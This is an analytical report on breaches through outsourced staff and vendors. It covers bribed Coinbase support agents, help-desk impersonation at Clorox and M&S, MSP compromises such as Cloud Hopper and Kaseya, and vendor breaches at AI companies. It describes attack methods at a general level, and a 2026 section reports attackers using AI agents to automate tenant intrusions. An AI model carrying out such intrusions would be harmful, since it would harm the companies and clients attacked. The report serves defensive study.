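Estimates of the Indore agents' pay vary. A source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month, or $6,000 to $8,400 a year. White cited reports that Coinbase's offshore agents earned less than $5,000 a year. The plaintiffs seem to agree with the lower figure. According to Cryptonewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named*, they estimated the bribes at $500,000 or more and said this equaled the annual salaries of more than 100 employees, which implies less than $5,000 each.

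On these figures, an agent earned about as much from one photograph as from one or two weeks of work. Two hundred photographs in a day would have brought in $40,000, nearly five years' pay even at the highest estimate. The sum is so large that the criminals probably didn't pay this rate on many days, and the plaintiffs' other numbers also suggest that they did not.

| Pictures at $200 each | Total bribes |
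|---|---|
| 2,500 | $500,000, the plaintiffs' minimum |
| 10,000, one for each customer on the phone | $2 million |
| 69,000, one for each affected customer | $13.8 million |

At $200 a picture, the plaintiffs' minimum of $500,000 would therefore have paid for only a quarter of the customers on one employee's phone. The real total may have been several times higher than that minimum. The price may also have fallen as the volume grew, or applied only to customers with large balances. A picture of a list could show four or more customers at once, and the employee may have photographed records that she never sold. Without payment records there is no way to choose between these explanations, so the $200 is best read as what some agents received for some pictures.

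Even the full price of $200 per photographed record was small compared with what a buyer could steal. Spektor's victims lost almost $160,000 each on average, though there is no proof that his information came from bribed agents. One successful call that brought in that amount would cover the price of nearly 800 records.

### Low pay or broad access

Sergio Garcia, founder of the cryptocurrency investigations firm Tracelon, told Weiss and Roberts that badly paid support agents are "the weakest point in the chain" because they have an economic reason to accept bribes. The pay figures partly support his claim. An offer of $200 for a few seconds of work is tempting to someone who earns that much in two weeks, and would mean much less to someone on an American salary. Low pay probably made agents easier to recruit and kept the bribes small.

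Pay explains less about who accepted the bribes. The reported wages were above India's economic output per person, so these jobs were not badly paid by local standards. The agents' colleagues presumably earned similar wages, and if TaskUs is right that only two employees stole data, nearly all of those colleagues stayed honest. If the plaintiffs are right, managers also took part, and they would normally earn more than the agents.

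Well-paid employees have sold data too. In 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed media partnerships at Twitter in the United States, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had looked up account information about critics of the Saudi government, and had received a luxury watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Because his buyers were officials of a rich state who wanted information on only a few people, they could afford far more than $200 a record.

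Higher wages would therefore raise the cost of a bribe without ruling one out. If Coinbase used agents who earned ten times as much, and the price of a photograph also rose tenfold, to $2,000, criminals who stole the Brooklyn average from one customer could still buy about 80 photographs. Buying random records would be less profitable, but agents could see balances, so criminals could ask them to photograph only the records of rich customers.

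Access and monitoring have a more direct effect on the size of a theft. Whatever their wage, agents who can open any account have an almost unlimited number of records to sell. Restricting them to accounts whose owners have asked for help limits what they can sell to the records that come up in a normal day's work. Okta adopted a version of this rule when it made engineers ask a customer's administrator for permission to view the customer's tenant. Support staff sometimes need to look at an account before its owner notices a problem, but a company can log such exceptions and limit their number.

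Coinbase responded to both explanations. It announced a new support hub in the United States, where wages are higher, along with stronger controls and monitoring at all its locations and more spending on detecting insiders. The controls, monitoring and detection seem more important than the new hub, because the agents who sold the records had permission to see them. Someone still has to approve exceptions to the controls, and if team leaders in Indore took part, as the plaintiffs allege, the outsourcer should not be the only one approving them.

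## How callers deceived outsourced IT help desks

Unlike the bribed agents in the Coinbase case, who knew they were selling customers' records, an IT help-desk agent can unknowingly let an attacker in by believing a caller who pretends to be a locked-out employee. Agents of the outsourcer Cognizant allegedly let an attacker into the systems of Clorox, an American maker of household products, this way in August 2023. Clorox says the attack cost it $380 million. Attackers also used impersonation to get into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) in April 2025. That attack also involved an outside firm, which M&S's chairman did not name.

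### Why one reset can defeat strong authentication

Help desks reset passwords and also replace employees' lost phones and hardware keys. If an agent registers an attacker's device, the attacker passes every later MFA check as the employee, and the login system detects nothing wrong.

Even a hardware key can't protect an account if a caller can persuade a help desk agent to remove the key, so the account's security depends on the questions the agent asks to verify the caller's identity.

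In the Okta case, an intruder who reset a password would also have needed access to the user's mailbox. A help desk that tells callers their new password removes that need. The damage can spread quickly because many companies use single sign-on, in which one login opens email, file storage and other programs.

### Scattered Spider's turn to the telephone

Scattered Spider is a loose group of English-speaking criminals who, like Lapsus$ before them, break into large companies mainly by deceiving people. They steal data, demand money to keep it private, and sometimes also encrypt the victim's files. The main official description is *Scattered Spider* (2025), a joint advisory from the FBI, CISA and five agencies in Canada, Australia and Britain. It says the group targets large companies and their "contracted" IT help desks, as did the first version, which the FBI and CISA published in November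 2023.

The group used to rely on mass phishing. It sent texts and emails linking to fake login pages with the target's name in the address, and its members phoned employees while posing as IT staff. The July 2025 revision, which draws on FBI investigations up to that June, includes more about attackers who call IT while posing as employees.

These attacks often take several calls. The callers find out what the help desk requires for a reset, collect that information about one employee, and then ask for the reset. They get some of the information from social media, leaked databases and commercial data services, and the rest from other employees. The caller may therefore answer every question correctly, even when the agent follows the procedure exactly.

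Once inside, the attackers register their own MFA devices and install ordinary remote-support programs, which security software may not flag. They search for stored passwords, backups and source code. They also read the victim's emails and chat messages about the intrusion and often join the conference calls where staff discuss how to stop it, so the company has to check who is on those calls.

The joint advisory names no victims, does not count help-desk calls, and takes part of its description from security firms' published reports. It is good evidence that the method is common, but little evidence of how often it works. The best indication of the group's scale comes from an American indictment of a British member, Thalha Jubair. According to Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026), prosecutors allege 120 intrusions involving 47 American organisations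 between May 2022 and September 2025, and at least $115 million in ransoms. Those totals do not separate help-desk calls from other methods of entry.

### The Clorox calls

Cognizant had run Clorox's help desk for more than ten years when the attack took place. Clorox sued Cognizant in a California court in July 2025. The complaint gives an unusually detailed account of how callers deceived the help desk because it draws on recordings of the calls, but it quotes only excerpts that Clorox's lawyers chose. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the complaint as a 19-page document with some parts blacked out.

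The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the alleged calls. On August 11, 2023, a caller posing as an employee asked for a new password for the employee's Okta account. The caller also lacked the password for Clorox's virtual private network, so the agent reset both. Over three calls that day, the help desk also reset the employee's Microsoft MFA twice, reset the Okta login again, and changed the phone number that received login codes by text.

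Agents made six changes to one person's login in a day, and Clorox says that none of them checked who was calling. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes one transcript from a Reuters report in which a caller has no password and the agent offers to "provide the password to you".

The attacker used the first account to learn about Clorox's network and then chose a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the attacker got the help desk to reset that person's Okta and Microsoft MFA, which gave the attacker privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand.

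Under Clorox's procedure, updated in January 2023, agents were supposed to send callers to MyID, a tool that let employees verify their identity and reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask callers for their username and their manager's name. After a reset, the agent had to email the employee and the manager. Clorox alleges that the agents did none of this.

The complaint also says that Clorox's service desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week and in February asked them to adopt the new procedure. According to a Register report reposted by CISO2CISO, Cognizant's team leader eventually confirmed the task was complete with the comment "Educated the team". Clorox calls this a lie, but it may have been an honest report of training that had little effect. Either way, Clorox seems to have relied on its vendor's word, when a few test calls could have shown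 how agents behaved.

Even if the agents had followed the fallback procedure, they might not have stopped a well-prepared caller, because Scattered Spider collects facts such as usernames and managers' names in advance. The emails were probably the better protection, because the real employee or the manager could have reported a reset that neither had requested. But the emails would have arrived after the reset, so someone would have had to read them quickly.

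Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's security system "inept". Clorox disagrees about the scope, claiming that Cognizant played "critical roles in Clorox's cyber environment", as quoted in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*.

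Both companies' arguments have merit. A vendor whose agents can reset passwords and MFA controls an important part of its client's security, even if the contract describes the work as support. If the transcripts are accurate, the agents' work is hard to defend as reasonable. But Clorox also let a caller gain access to an IT security employee's account through an ordinary help-desk call, and within hours of the first login, the attacker had one that could endanger the whole network.

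Clorox says repairs cost $49 million, so most of the $380 million is presumably lost business. It reported 6 percent lower sales volume in the six months after the attack, and it had recovered $100 million from insurers by July 2025. Security Boulevard attributes the attack to Scattered Spider, but nobody had claimed responsibility, and the complaint does not confirm whether ransomware was involved.

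### Marks & Spencer and the unnamed third party

M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, gave the most direct public account of the attack to MPs on the Business and Trade Sub-Committee, in *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers got in on April 17, 2025, through what he called "sophisticated impersonation". He said they "appeared as an individual, with their details", rather than simply asking for a new password, and that the point of entry also involved a third party.

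Norman did not say that the attackers called a help desk, nor did he identify the third party or the person they impersonated. The criminal investigation was still under way, and the committee's chair had invited him to be careful about what he disclosed. His account fits the method in the joint advisory well, but it does not establish whether an outsourcer's agent performed a reset or the attackers impersonated an outside worker.

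M&S noticed the intruders two days later, on Easter Saturday, and told the public on April 22. The attackers did not contact the company directly for about a week. Norman thought they had worked with DragonForce, a ransomware operation. M&S shut down many systems itself to contain the attack, and its corporate affairs director said more than half were never affected.

About 50,000 people used M&S's systems, including shop staff, contractors and outsourced workers in India, and Norman argued that an attacker needed to succeed with only one of them. He concluded that a company should assume someone will get in. Old and new systems at M&S were closely connected, which made it harder to confine an intruder to one part of the network. As at Target, a deceived or careless outsider may have let the attacker in, but the damage owed more to the client's own network.

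| Effect on M&S | Amount or duration |
|---|---|
| Online clothing orders suspended | Seven weeks |
| Early estimate of lost profit, before insurance | £300 million |
| Adjusted profit before tax, year to March 2025 | £881.1 million |
| Adjusted profit before tax, year to March 2026 | £671.4 million |
| Insurance payout | £100 million |
| Direct costs of the attack | £131.3 million |

M&S (2026) gives the profit figures, and Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026) gives the direct costs and the length of the suspension. Adjusted profit fell by about £210 million. That profit included the insurance payout, according to MarketBeat (2026), so the fall would otherwise have been about £310 million, close to the early estimate. Other changes in trading also affected the result. M&S excluded the direct costs from adjusted profit, so they are additional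 to the fall.

Suspending online orders caused only part of the loss. Norman told MPs that each week without online trading cost about £10 million in profit, or £70 million over seven weeks. The attack also disrupted food supplies, and rebuilding continued for months after the website reopened. For a time M&S allowed no remote work on its systems, and everyone restoring them had to work inside a secure data centre. MarketBeat reports that the direct costs included extra staff to replace remote outsourced technology teams.

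Sharecast News' *M&S profits slump 25% after cyber attack hits sales* (2026) reported that the attackers also took customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and order histories, but no financial details.

### What Tata Consultancy Services denies

Press reports soon focused on Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian outsourcer that ran M&S's IT service desk. Nobody has publicly established that TCS was the third party Norman mentioned, but it was an obvious suspect because its staff had authority to reset passwords, according to Retail Systems' *M&S ends TCS helpdesk contract*.

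TCS denies responsibility. In June 2025 one of its directors told shareholders that "no TCS systems or users were compromised" and that the investigation did not include TCS, according to Retail Systems' *TCS denies breach in wake of M&S cyber attack*. That October, in a filing to Indian stock exchanges titled *Clarification on the article published by ‘The Telegraph’* (2025), TCS said it had scanned its own networks and concluded that "the vulnerabilities" did not originate there. It added that another firm provided M&S's cybersecurity.

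These statements do not rule out that a caller deceived a help-desk agent. Resetting an M&S password for such a caller would not compromise any TCS computer or account, so a scan of TCS's network would probably find nothing wrong. Call recordings and reset logs from the days before April 17 would be better evidence, but neither company has published them. If the investigation did not cover TCS, the denial is also based mostly on TCS's own checks.

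The published evidence against TCS is weak too. Beyond the Vote's *Letter to Tata Consultancy Services relating to cyber attacks* (2025) cites a BBC report that the extortionists sent their email to M&S from an account allegedly belonging to a TCS employee. But intruders already inside a network can send messages from any account they control, so the email does not show how they entered.

TCS said that M&S had started the service desk tender in January 2025 and chosen other bidders well before the attack, though the end of the contract in July looked like a punishment. M&S also dated the tender to January, People Matters reported. The two companies renewed their wider partnership in April 2026, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *TCS renews its partnership with Marks and Spencer*. The renewal suggests that M&S still trusted TCS with other work or would have found it costly to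 replace.

Liam Byrne, who chaired the parliamentary committee, wrote to TCS in September 2025 about its role at M&S, the food retailer Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which had all been attacked that year. Computer Weekly noted that TCS served all three. According to People Matters, TCS replied that it had found no evidence of a compromise and had more than 200 British clients. A vendor that large will probably have clients among the victims of any big campaign, so the overlap alone is weak evidence against TCS.

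### Whether outsourcing is the cause

The best way to isolate the effect of outsourcing would be to compare similar attacks on outsourced and in-house help desks. The September 2023 ransomware attack on the casino company MGM Resorts is often discussed alongside Clorox. It disrupted parts of Las Vegas for days and cost an estimated $100 million, according to *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026). But it is not established whether MGM's own employees or an outsourcer ran its help desk, so the case doesn't show whether outsourcing made a difference.

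The joint advisory offers better evidence that callers can deceive a company's direct employees, with no outsourcing involved. Scattered Spider's members also phoned these employees while posing as the help desk, and persuaded some of them to share one-time codes or install remote-control software.

Outsourcing may make the deception easier. Agents who work in another country, perhaps for several clients, are unlikely to recognise an employee's voice or know that a manager is on holiday. A vendor may also reward its agents for closing calls quickly, though neither the Clorox complaint as reported nor the M&S evidence shows that this happened. The clearest problem at Clorox was that one company wrote the procedure and another had to train people to follow it.

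Bringing the help desk in-house would fix that division but leave the agents' powers unchanged. An employee who can replace anyone's MFA device after a short conversation is nearly as dangerous as an outsourced agent with the same power.

### Identity checks for a prepared caller

Clorox and M&S seem to have had different problems. Clorox says its outsourced help desk agents asked no identity questions, and better training or supervision might have corrected that. The people who deceived M&S had the right details, so a more diligent agent asking the same questions might also have let them in. Criminals can learn the answers to questions about employee numbers, managers and birthdays.

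Better checks make the caller prove control of something the company already trusts. An agent can hang up and call the number in the staff directory, or ask the employee's manager to approve the request through a separate channel. If an employee has lost every device, the company can require an office visit or a video call with a colleague who knows them. All of these checks can fail. For example, the call-back fails if the attacker has taken over the phone number, and in the Clorox case an agent allegedly changed the number for login codes at the caller's request.

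Software can enforce some of these rules, as it did when Okta's engineers wanted to view a customer's account as an administrator. A help-desk program could block the replacement of an MFA device until a manager approves it, which would help agents resist persuasive callers and protect the client if an agent is careless. It could also send requests about administrators and security staff to a smaller team, and block further resets after the second one in a day. The limit on resets would have been enough to interrupt the alleged Clorox calls early.

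Most people who call a help desk really are locked out, so such rules can keep legitimate employees from working. At a company with 50,000 users, this will happen to some employees even if wrongful refusals are rare. It therefore makes sense to apply the slowest checks to accounts with the most access and to requests to replace a password and a second factor together.

The joint advisory's mitigations include hardware keys or similar MFA, network segmentation, monitoring for risky logins and training against deceptive calls, but no rule for how a help desk should identify a caller. It refers readers to separate advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It also recommends that companies test their defences against the techniques it lists, which include calls to help desks. Test calls would also show how often agents refuse impostors, which lawsuits cannot show because nobody sues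 over a failed attempt.

### Arrests and convictions

British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 in July 2025 over the attacks on M&S, Co-op and the department store Harrods. Sources told Krebs on Security that one of the four was Owen Flowers and that he had also taken part in the MGM attack (*UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*, 2025).

Flowers and Jubair pleaded guilty in June 2026 to a different crime, the August 2024 attack on Transport for London. Flowers also admitted conspiring to hack two American healthcare companies. A court sent Flowers and Jubair to prison in July, according to *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The reported pleas do not cover the M&S or MGM attacks, so the allegations about Flowers's part in them remain unproven.

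In July 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest and extradition of another suspected Scattered Spider member, a teenager (Muncaster, 2026, *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US*). Ahmed Elbadawy, an early member, pleaded guilty that September. Prosecutors want him to forfeit about $17.6 million in cryptocurrency, luxury cars, jewellery and designer bags (Kapko, 2026, *Early Scattered Spider member pleads guilty to cybercrime spree*).

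On November 17, 2026, a federal court sentenced Tyler Buchanan to six years in prison for his part in a phishing campaign that stole more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals. According to Krebs on Security, the crimes Buchanan admitted began with text messages in the summer of 2022, a year before anyone attacked MGM or called Clorox's help desk. Martin, however, writes that the charges against Buchanan and four others also covered the MGM attack.

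## How attackers reached clients through managed service providers

A managed service provider (MSP) administers computers for many clients, so an attacker who takes over its tools can enter dozens of companies within hours. Deceiving a help-desk agent over the phone usually gives an attacker access to only one company's network. Hackers whom the United States has linked to Chinese intelligence went through MSPs for years to steal trade secrets. In July 2021 a ransomware gang used the same method to attack as many as 1,500 small businesses at once.

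### One console for every client

MSPs often work through remote monitoring and management (RMM) software. The MSP installs a small program on each client computer, and the program takes instructions from a server that the MSP controls. From the server's console, a technician can send the same command to a group of machines at once. The command is usually routine, such as installing an update, but the program needs extensive rights to carry it out, and those rights also allow it to install ransomware.

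The client's own defences are of little use here because the command arrives over a connection the client set up on purpose. The Record described a flaw in one RMM product, N-central, that let attackers take full control of an MSP's server without a password and, from there, get into every computer it managed. An MSP could limit such damage by giving each client a separate console with separate logins, but it has a commercial reason not to, since managing all its clients from one place is much of what makes it cheap.

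An attacker can take control of the console by stealing a technician's login. MFA makes this harder, but it doesn't help if a flaw in the RMM software lets an attacker bypass the login. Fixing the flaw requires a software update, which the client usually cannot install because the MSP runs the server.

A dishonest MSP employee doesn't need a stolen password or a software flaw to reach clients' systems. The best protections are logs that technicians cannot edit and rules that limit what a single technician can do, such as requiring a colleague to approve any command sent to many clients. The published accounts of the campaigns below do not describe a bribed or disloyal technician, but Lapsus$ advertised for insiders at hosting companies, so criminals have at least looked for people in comparable jobs.

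### Cloud Hopper and the stolen administrator logins

The accountancy firm PwC UK and the defence company BAE Systems named an espionage campaign against MSPs and their clients Cloud Hopper. Their report, *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017), is based partly on PwC's work for victims since late 2016. The firms blamed APT10, a hacking group they thought "highly likely" (a probability of 76 to 90 percent) to be based in China. The group registered web domains and worked inside victims' networks mainly during Chinese office hours, and the industries it targeted matched Beijing's economic plans. One family of its malware did not fit those hours, which the firms attributed to either deliberate disguise or an individual's side project.

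In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with conspiracy and identity theft. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment* (2018) alleges that they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence agency. According to CCDCOE's *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*, an entry in an online guide to the law of cyber operations, Britain, Australia and New Zealand also publicly blamed the Chinese government, which denied any involvement. The allies may have relied on some of the same intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be. Both defendants live in China, which makes a trial unlikely.

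The indictment and the technical report agree closely on how the campaign worked:

- The group generally started with emails written for a particular recipient, with malware hidden in an attachment.
- The malware, disguised as ordinary operating system files, stole administrators' logins from the MSP's computers.
- With those logins, the hackers opened remote desktop connections to other machines at the MSP and at its clients.
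- They packed the files they wanted into compressed archives and moved them to another computer at the MSP or at a different client.
- From there they sent the archives to their own servers and usually deleted the copies they had left behind.

The stolen logins were valuable because most of the ones PwC and BAE Systems saw had administrator rights. They also let the hackers control client computers without installing malware on them, so there was nothing for antivirus software to detect there. The group looked especially for systems on which an MSP and its client used the same credentials. Sending stolen data out through the MSP helped hide the theft, because a client's security staff would have seen data going to their own MSP, as it did every day.

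PwC UK and BAE Systems found that the hackers entered the networks of clients that fitted their targeting profile. Once inside, they put malware on unimportant machines that administrators rarely looked at, as well as on the servers that controlled logins. In one case they spent more than an hour trying to reach the internet from a computer that had no connection to it, then deleted the malware and all its supporting files. Prosecutors allege that soon after a security firm published a list of the group's domains in April 2017, the month of the Cloud Hopper report, the group switched to new domains and new versions of its malware.

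According to the indictment, the campaign had begun by 2014, so it probably ran for about three years before the public heard of it. The indictment lists 14 victims by type, including a global bank, a biotechnology company and a drilling company, and places victims in at least 12 countries. It describes one MSP, with offices in New York, whose clients' data the hackers compromised, but it does not give the total number of MSPs involved.

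Larger numbers often appear alongside the figures for breaches through managed service providers. *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, also mentions more than 45 technology companies and agencies, and the personal details of over 100,000 US Navy personnel. Those companies and agencies were victims of an earlier campaign, in which the group emailed its victims directly. Prosecutors do not trace the Navy theft to a managed service provider.

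### Kaseya and the flaw in the management server

Kaseya makes an RMM product called VSA. On July 2, 2021, the Friday before a US holiday weekend, the ransomware gang REvil took control of VSA servers that Kaseya's customers ran on their own premises. According to Kaseya's incident report, quoted by TechTarget, the gang used previously unknown flaws to get past the login and run commands. It then used VSA's normal functions to send ransomware to the computers that each server managed. Kaseya found no sign that anyone had tampered with the product's code. The attackers did not need to plant anything in a Kaseya update because the servers they had taken over already managed the clients' computers.

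Kaseya shut down access to VSA within an hour of hearing about the attack, according to Channel Futures, a trade publication for managed service providers. That Sunday the gang demanded $70 million, or about $47,000 for each of 1,500 victims.

Kaseya said the attack affected fewer than 60 direct customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses further down the chain, in a statement reproduced by Rapid7 (2021). CBS News' *Up to 1,500 businesses compromised by latest ransomware attack, Kaseya CEO says* gives a range of 800 to 1,500 for those businesses, typically dentists' offices, small accountants and local restaurants. Channel Futures reported about 50 direct customers, about 35 of them MSPs.

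Dividing 800 to 1,500 businesses by 35 MSPs gives about 23 to 43 clients per provider. This excludes those of the 60 customers that were not MSPs, since they presumably had no clients of their own to infect.

Kaseya's figures also suggest that REvil infected most of the clients it could reach rather than choosing among them. ITPro's *Up to 1,500 organizations compromised in Kaseya ransomware attack* gives the company's total as 35,000 customers, and CBS News reported that these customers managed 800,000 to 1 million businesses, an average of 23 to 29 each. The roughly 50 customers breached in the attack passed the ransomware on to an average of 16 to 30 businesses each. But this inference fails if Kaseya estimated the number of victims from its own averages, which it may have done.

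Outside experts doubted that Kaseya could count the victims. Jake Williams of the security firm BreachQuest told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that it was unclear how Kaseya would know, since the victims were its customers' clients, and that the real numbers could not be so low. REvil claimed to have infected more than a million devices. That is hard to believe because the businesses were small, and 1,500 of them with 30 computers each would have only 45,000. Kaseya had reason to understate the damage and REvil to exaggerate it, so the truth may well lie above Kaseya's count and far below REvil's.

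### Why spies chose and extortionists did not

An extortionist earns money from each victim that pays, and any business that needs its files might pay, so it makes sense to attack every client at once, before the MSP or the software maker can shut the server down. Secrecy matters only until the ransomware runs, because victims have to know about the attack to pay, so REvil was willing to give up its access to the VSA servers in an afternoon.

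APT10 wanted particular information, such as designs and business plans in industries that China hoped to develop, and had no use for data such as a dentist's appointments. Each additional client it entered would have added work and another chance of being noticed, and discovery at one client could have ended its access to the MSP and every other client. It therefore had good reason to enter few networks and stay for years. A thief who wanted one company's model weights would have similar reasons.

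Two campaigns are little evidence for a general rule, and other spies may have used MSPs without being discovered. The Record notes that criminals continued to attack through MSPs after Kaseya, with numerous ransomware attacks in 2024 on organisations downstream of ScreenConnect, a remote-access tool that many MSPs use.

### AI agents and the backup service

In October 2026 a group aligned with the Chinese state took a different approach from APT10 and targeted ConnectWise, which makes ScreenConnect and sells MSPs a service for backing up their clients' cloud data. The service needs standing permission to enter a client's Microsoft 365 tenant so that it can copy email and files. The attackers stole credentials belonging to the service and used them to sign in to tenants that had granted this permission.

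*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that the group, which it calls Storm-0940, used ARTEX, a free tool in which AI agents carry out most steps of an intrusion with little human help. In the days before the ConnectWise attack, the group tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times. The day after those attempts, it turned to ConnectWise and tried to enter more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft put the pace of this second attack at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, although it gave the same figure for the peak of the earlier password guessing.

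In some tenants the agents then explored the client's user directory, changed privileged roles and added their own credentials so that they could return after ConnectWise replaced the stolen ones. Microsoft did not disclose how many clients the attackers got into. It also cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove that they took any data.

AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026) quotes ConnectWise's chief executive, who accepted that a state-aligned group appeared to be responsible. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft had linked the group to the attacks by matching internet addresses published by ConnectWise with those in its own investigations. Microsoft told Greig that the group, Storm-0940, usually steals data, so its aim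 was probably espionage even though its methods were as conspicuous as a ransomware gang's.

Automation is a plausible reason for the change. APT10's operators had to explore each network by hand, so they had to choose which clients to pursue, while attackers using AI agents can try every client before choosing. Greig reports that in several cases the wider campaign went from selecting a target to privileged access in less than three hours, though most of its attempts failed. The activity was also conspicuous, which shortened the attackers' access. ConnectWise shut down the backup service about two days into the attack on it, whereas APT10 had kept its access to MSPs for years.

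### The ScreenConnect attacks of November 2026

Less than four weeks later, somebody attacked MSPs through ScreenConnect itself. The security firm Huntress noticed the activity on November 11 and described it in *SCKit Worm Installs Rogue ScreenConnect Clients and Session Cookie Relays*, named after the attackers' toolkit. An intruder with access to several MSPs' consoles sent commands to groups of client computers and installed extra copies of ScreenConnect under their own control. Otto (2026), in *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say*, gives Huntress's count of at least 288 computers at 48 organisations. The intruder reached about a third of them within ten minutes and all of them within about 90. A person watching for alerts could hardly have stopped the first hundred installations, so a rule requiring a second technician to approve mass commands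 would have been more useful.

Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that Huntress tracked at least six compromised MSPs. These compromises averaged about eight client organisations per MSP and six computers per organisation, well below the Kaseya figures.

Investigators disagree about how the intruder got in. Huntress traced the commands to RMM+, an add-on from an independent developer that lets other programs control ScreenConnect. The add-on bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts and MFA and required only a shared key. In two versions, the key was blank by default, and the add-on accepted a blank key. Most installations Huntress reviewed were legitimate ones that an MSP had added for a project and then "left in place". ConnectWise found the RMM+ family of add-ons in about 400 customers' systems and disabled them where it could, but stressed that having one did not prove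 a compromise.

Huntress nevertheless said its evidence pointed to stolen credentials or hijacked technician sessions as the attacker's first way into the consoles (Greig, 2026, *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations*). Another firm, Blackpoint Cyber, found that the toolkit exploited a ScreenConnect flaw that ConnectWise had fixed in September. Both explanations could be true, because a toolkit can contain several ways in, but it remains uncertain whether the attacker first used a stolen login or the software flaw.

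The toolkit could also attack an MSP through one of its clients. Microsoft's *SCKit abuses ScreenConnect to deploy remote access and target technician sessions* (Patil and Jasmin, 2026) highlighted this. When a technician connected to an infected computer to repair it, the malware tried to steal the technician's session token. With that token, an attacker could have used the console to reach the MSP's other clients. Huntress told Otto that these attempts had failed in every log it had recovered so far. ConnectWise warned that connecting to affected machines might have compromised technicians' workstations.

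A related series of attacks targeted MSP technicians. Huntress' *CVE-2026-84869 in ScreenConnect Exploited to Run Malicious Files on MSP Technician Accounts* covers the same September flaw. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the findings, *688,000 Requests and a 9-Second Takeover* (2026), between October 20 and November 16 attackers posing as guests in support sessions sent 42 MSPs' servers about 688,000 requests to run a file. They then waited for a technician to join, and when one did, they had their own copy of ScreenConnect on that technician's computer in about nine seconds. The flaw was in the program on the technician's machine, so an MSP that updated only its server was still exposed.

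By mid-November neither ConnectWise nor Huntress had named a culprit for the SCKit attacks. Their speed resembles that of the Kaseya attack, but an attacker who installs hidden remote access without encrypting anything could be preparing for extortion or espionage, or to sell the access.

### The victims nobody could count

| Campaign | Providers breached | Clients reached | Clients per provider |
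|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hopper, from 2014 | Several MSPs, total unpublished | 14 victims listed by type | Unknown |
| Kaseya, July 2021 | About 35 MSPs | 800 to 1,500 | 23 to 43 |
| ConnectWise backup service, October 2026 | One supplier to MSPs | Unknown; attackers tried more than 2,250 | Unknown |
| SCKit, November 2026 | At least 6 MSPs | At least 48 | About 8 |

The most quoted figure for Cloud Hopper's victims, "potentially thousands", comes from the PwC and BAE Systems report. It refers to the clients that APT10 could have reached through the MSPs, whereas the 14 companies in the indictment are those that prosecutors were prepared to list. PwC and BAE Systems thought they had seen only a small part of the group's operations. Even at known victims, investigators could not always tell what the hackers took, because the group deleted the archives of stolen data after sending them.

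The counts from 2026 are limited by what each company can see. Huntress presumably sees mainly the computers its customers have asked it to monitor, so its count of 48 organisations is a minimum. Microsoft can see sign-ins to its cloud but would need to examine each tenant to learn what an intruder did there.

Much of the counting therefore falls to the MSPs, who know which products each client uses. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) describes how Robert Cioffi, co-founder of an MSP in Yonkers, New York, heard about the stolen backup credentials on October 16. He remembered using the product on a couple of projects, so he and his staff assumed they had a problem until they could rule it out. They needed several hours to establish that neither the company nor its clients were affected. Huntress had found one client with a related product, which was already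 disabled. A small business whose MSP did not check would have had little chance of discovering an intrusion on its own.

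## Vendor breaches reported by AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Like other technology companies, AI companies rent servers and hire support agents, but they also depend on more specialised vendors. Mercor recruits experts who write and check training data. Fireworks AI runs and trains models for clients. Both firms suffered breaches in 2026. A group of outsiders also reportedly used a restricted Anthropic model through another vendor's systems.

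The harm from such a breach depends on what the vendor held. Stolen personal data can hurt the people it describes but reveals little about a model. Training methods, such as a developer's criteria for selecting data, could help a competitor build a similar model. Outsiders who gain access to a model can send it questions until someone revokes their access. Stealing the complete model weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model for years without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

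A breach at Mixpanel, an analytics firm, exposed only limited personal data. OpenAI used Mixpanel on the website where programmers manage their use of its models. According to OpenAI (2025), Mixpanel learned on November 9, 2025, that an attacker had exported a dataset with some identifying information about these programmers. The incident also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent support requests or logged in to the same site. OpenAI said the attacker did not get any chats, passwords, payment details or API keys, the codes that let a program use a model. The main remaining risk is probably that an impostor will use the data to sound credible, a risk Coinbase's customers also faced.

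### Mercor and the tampered library

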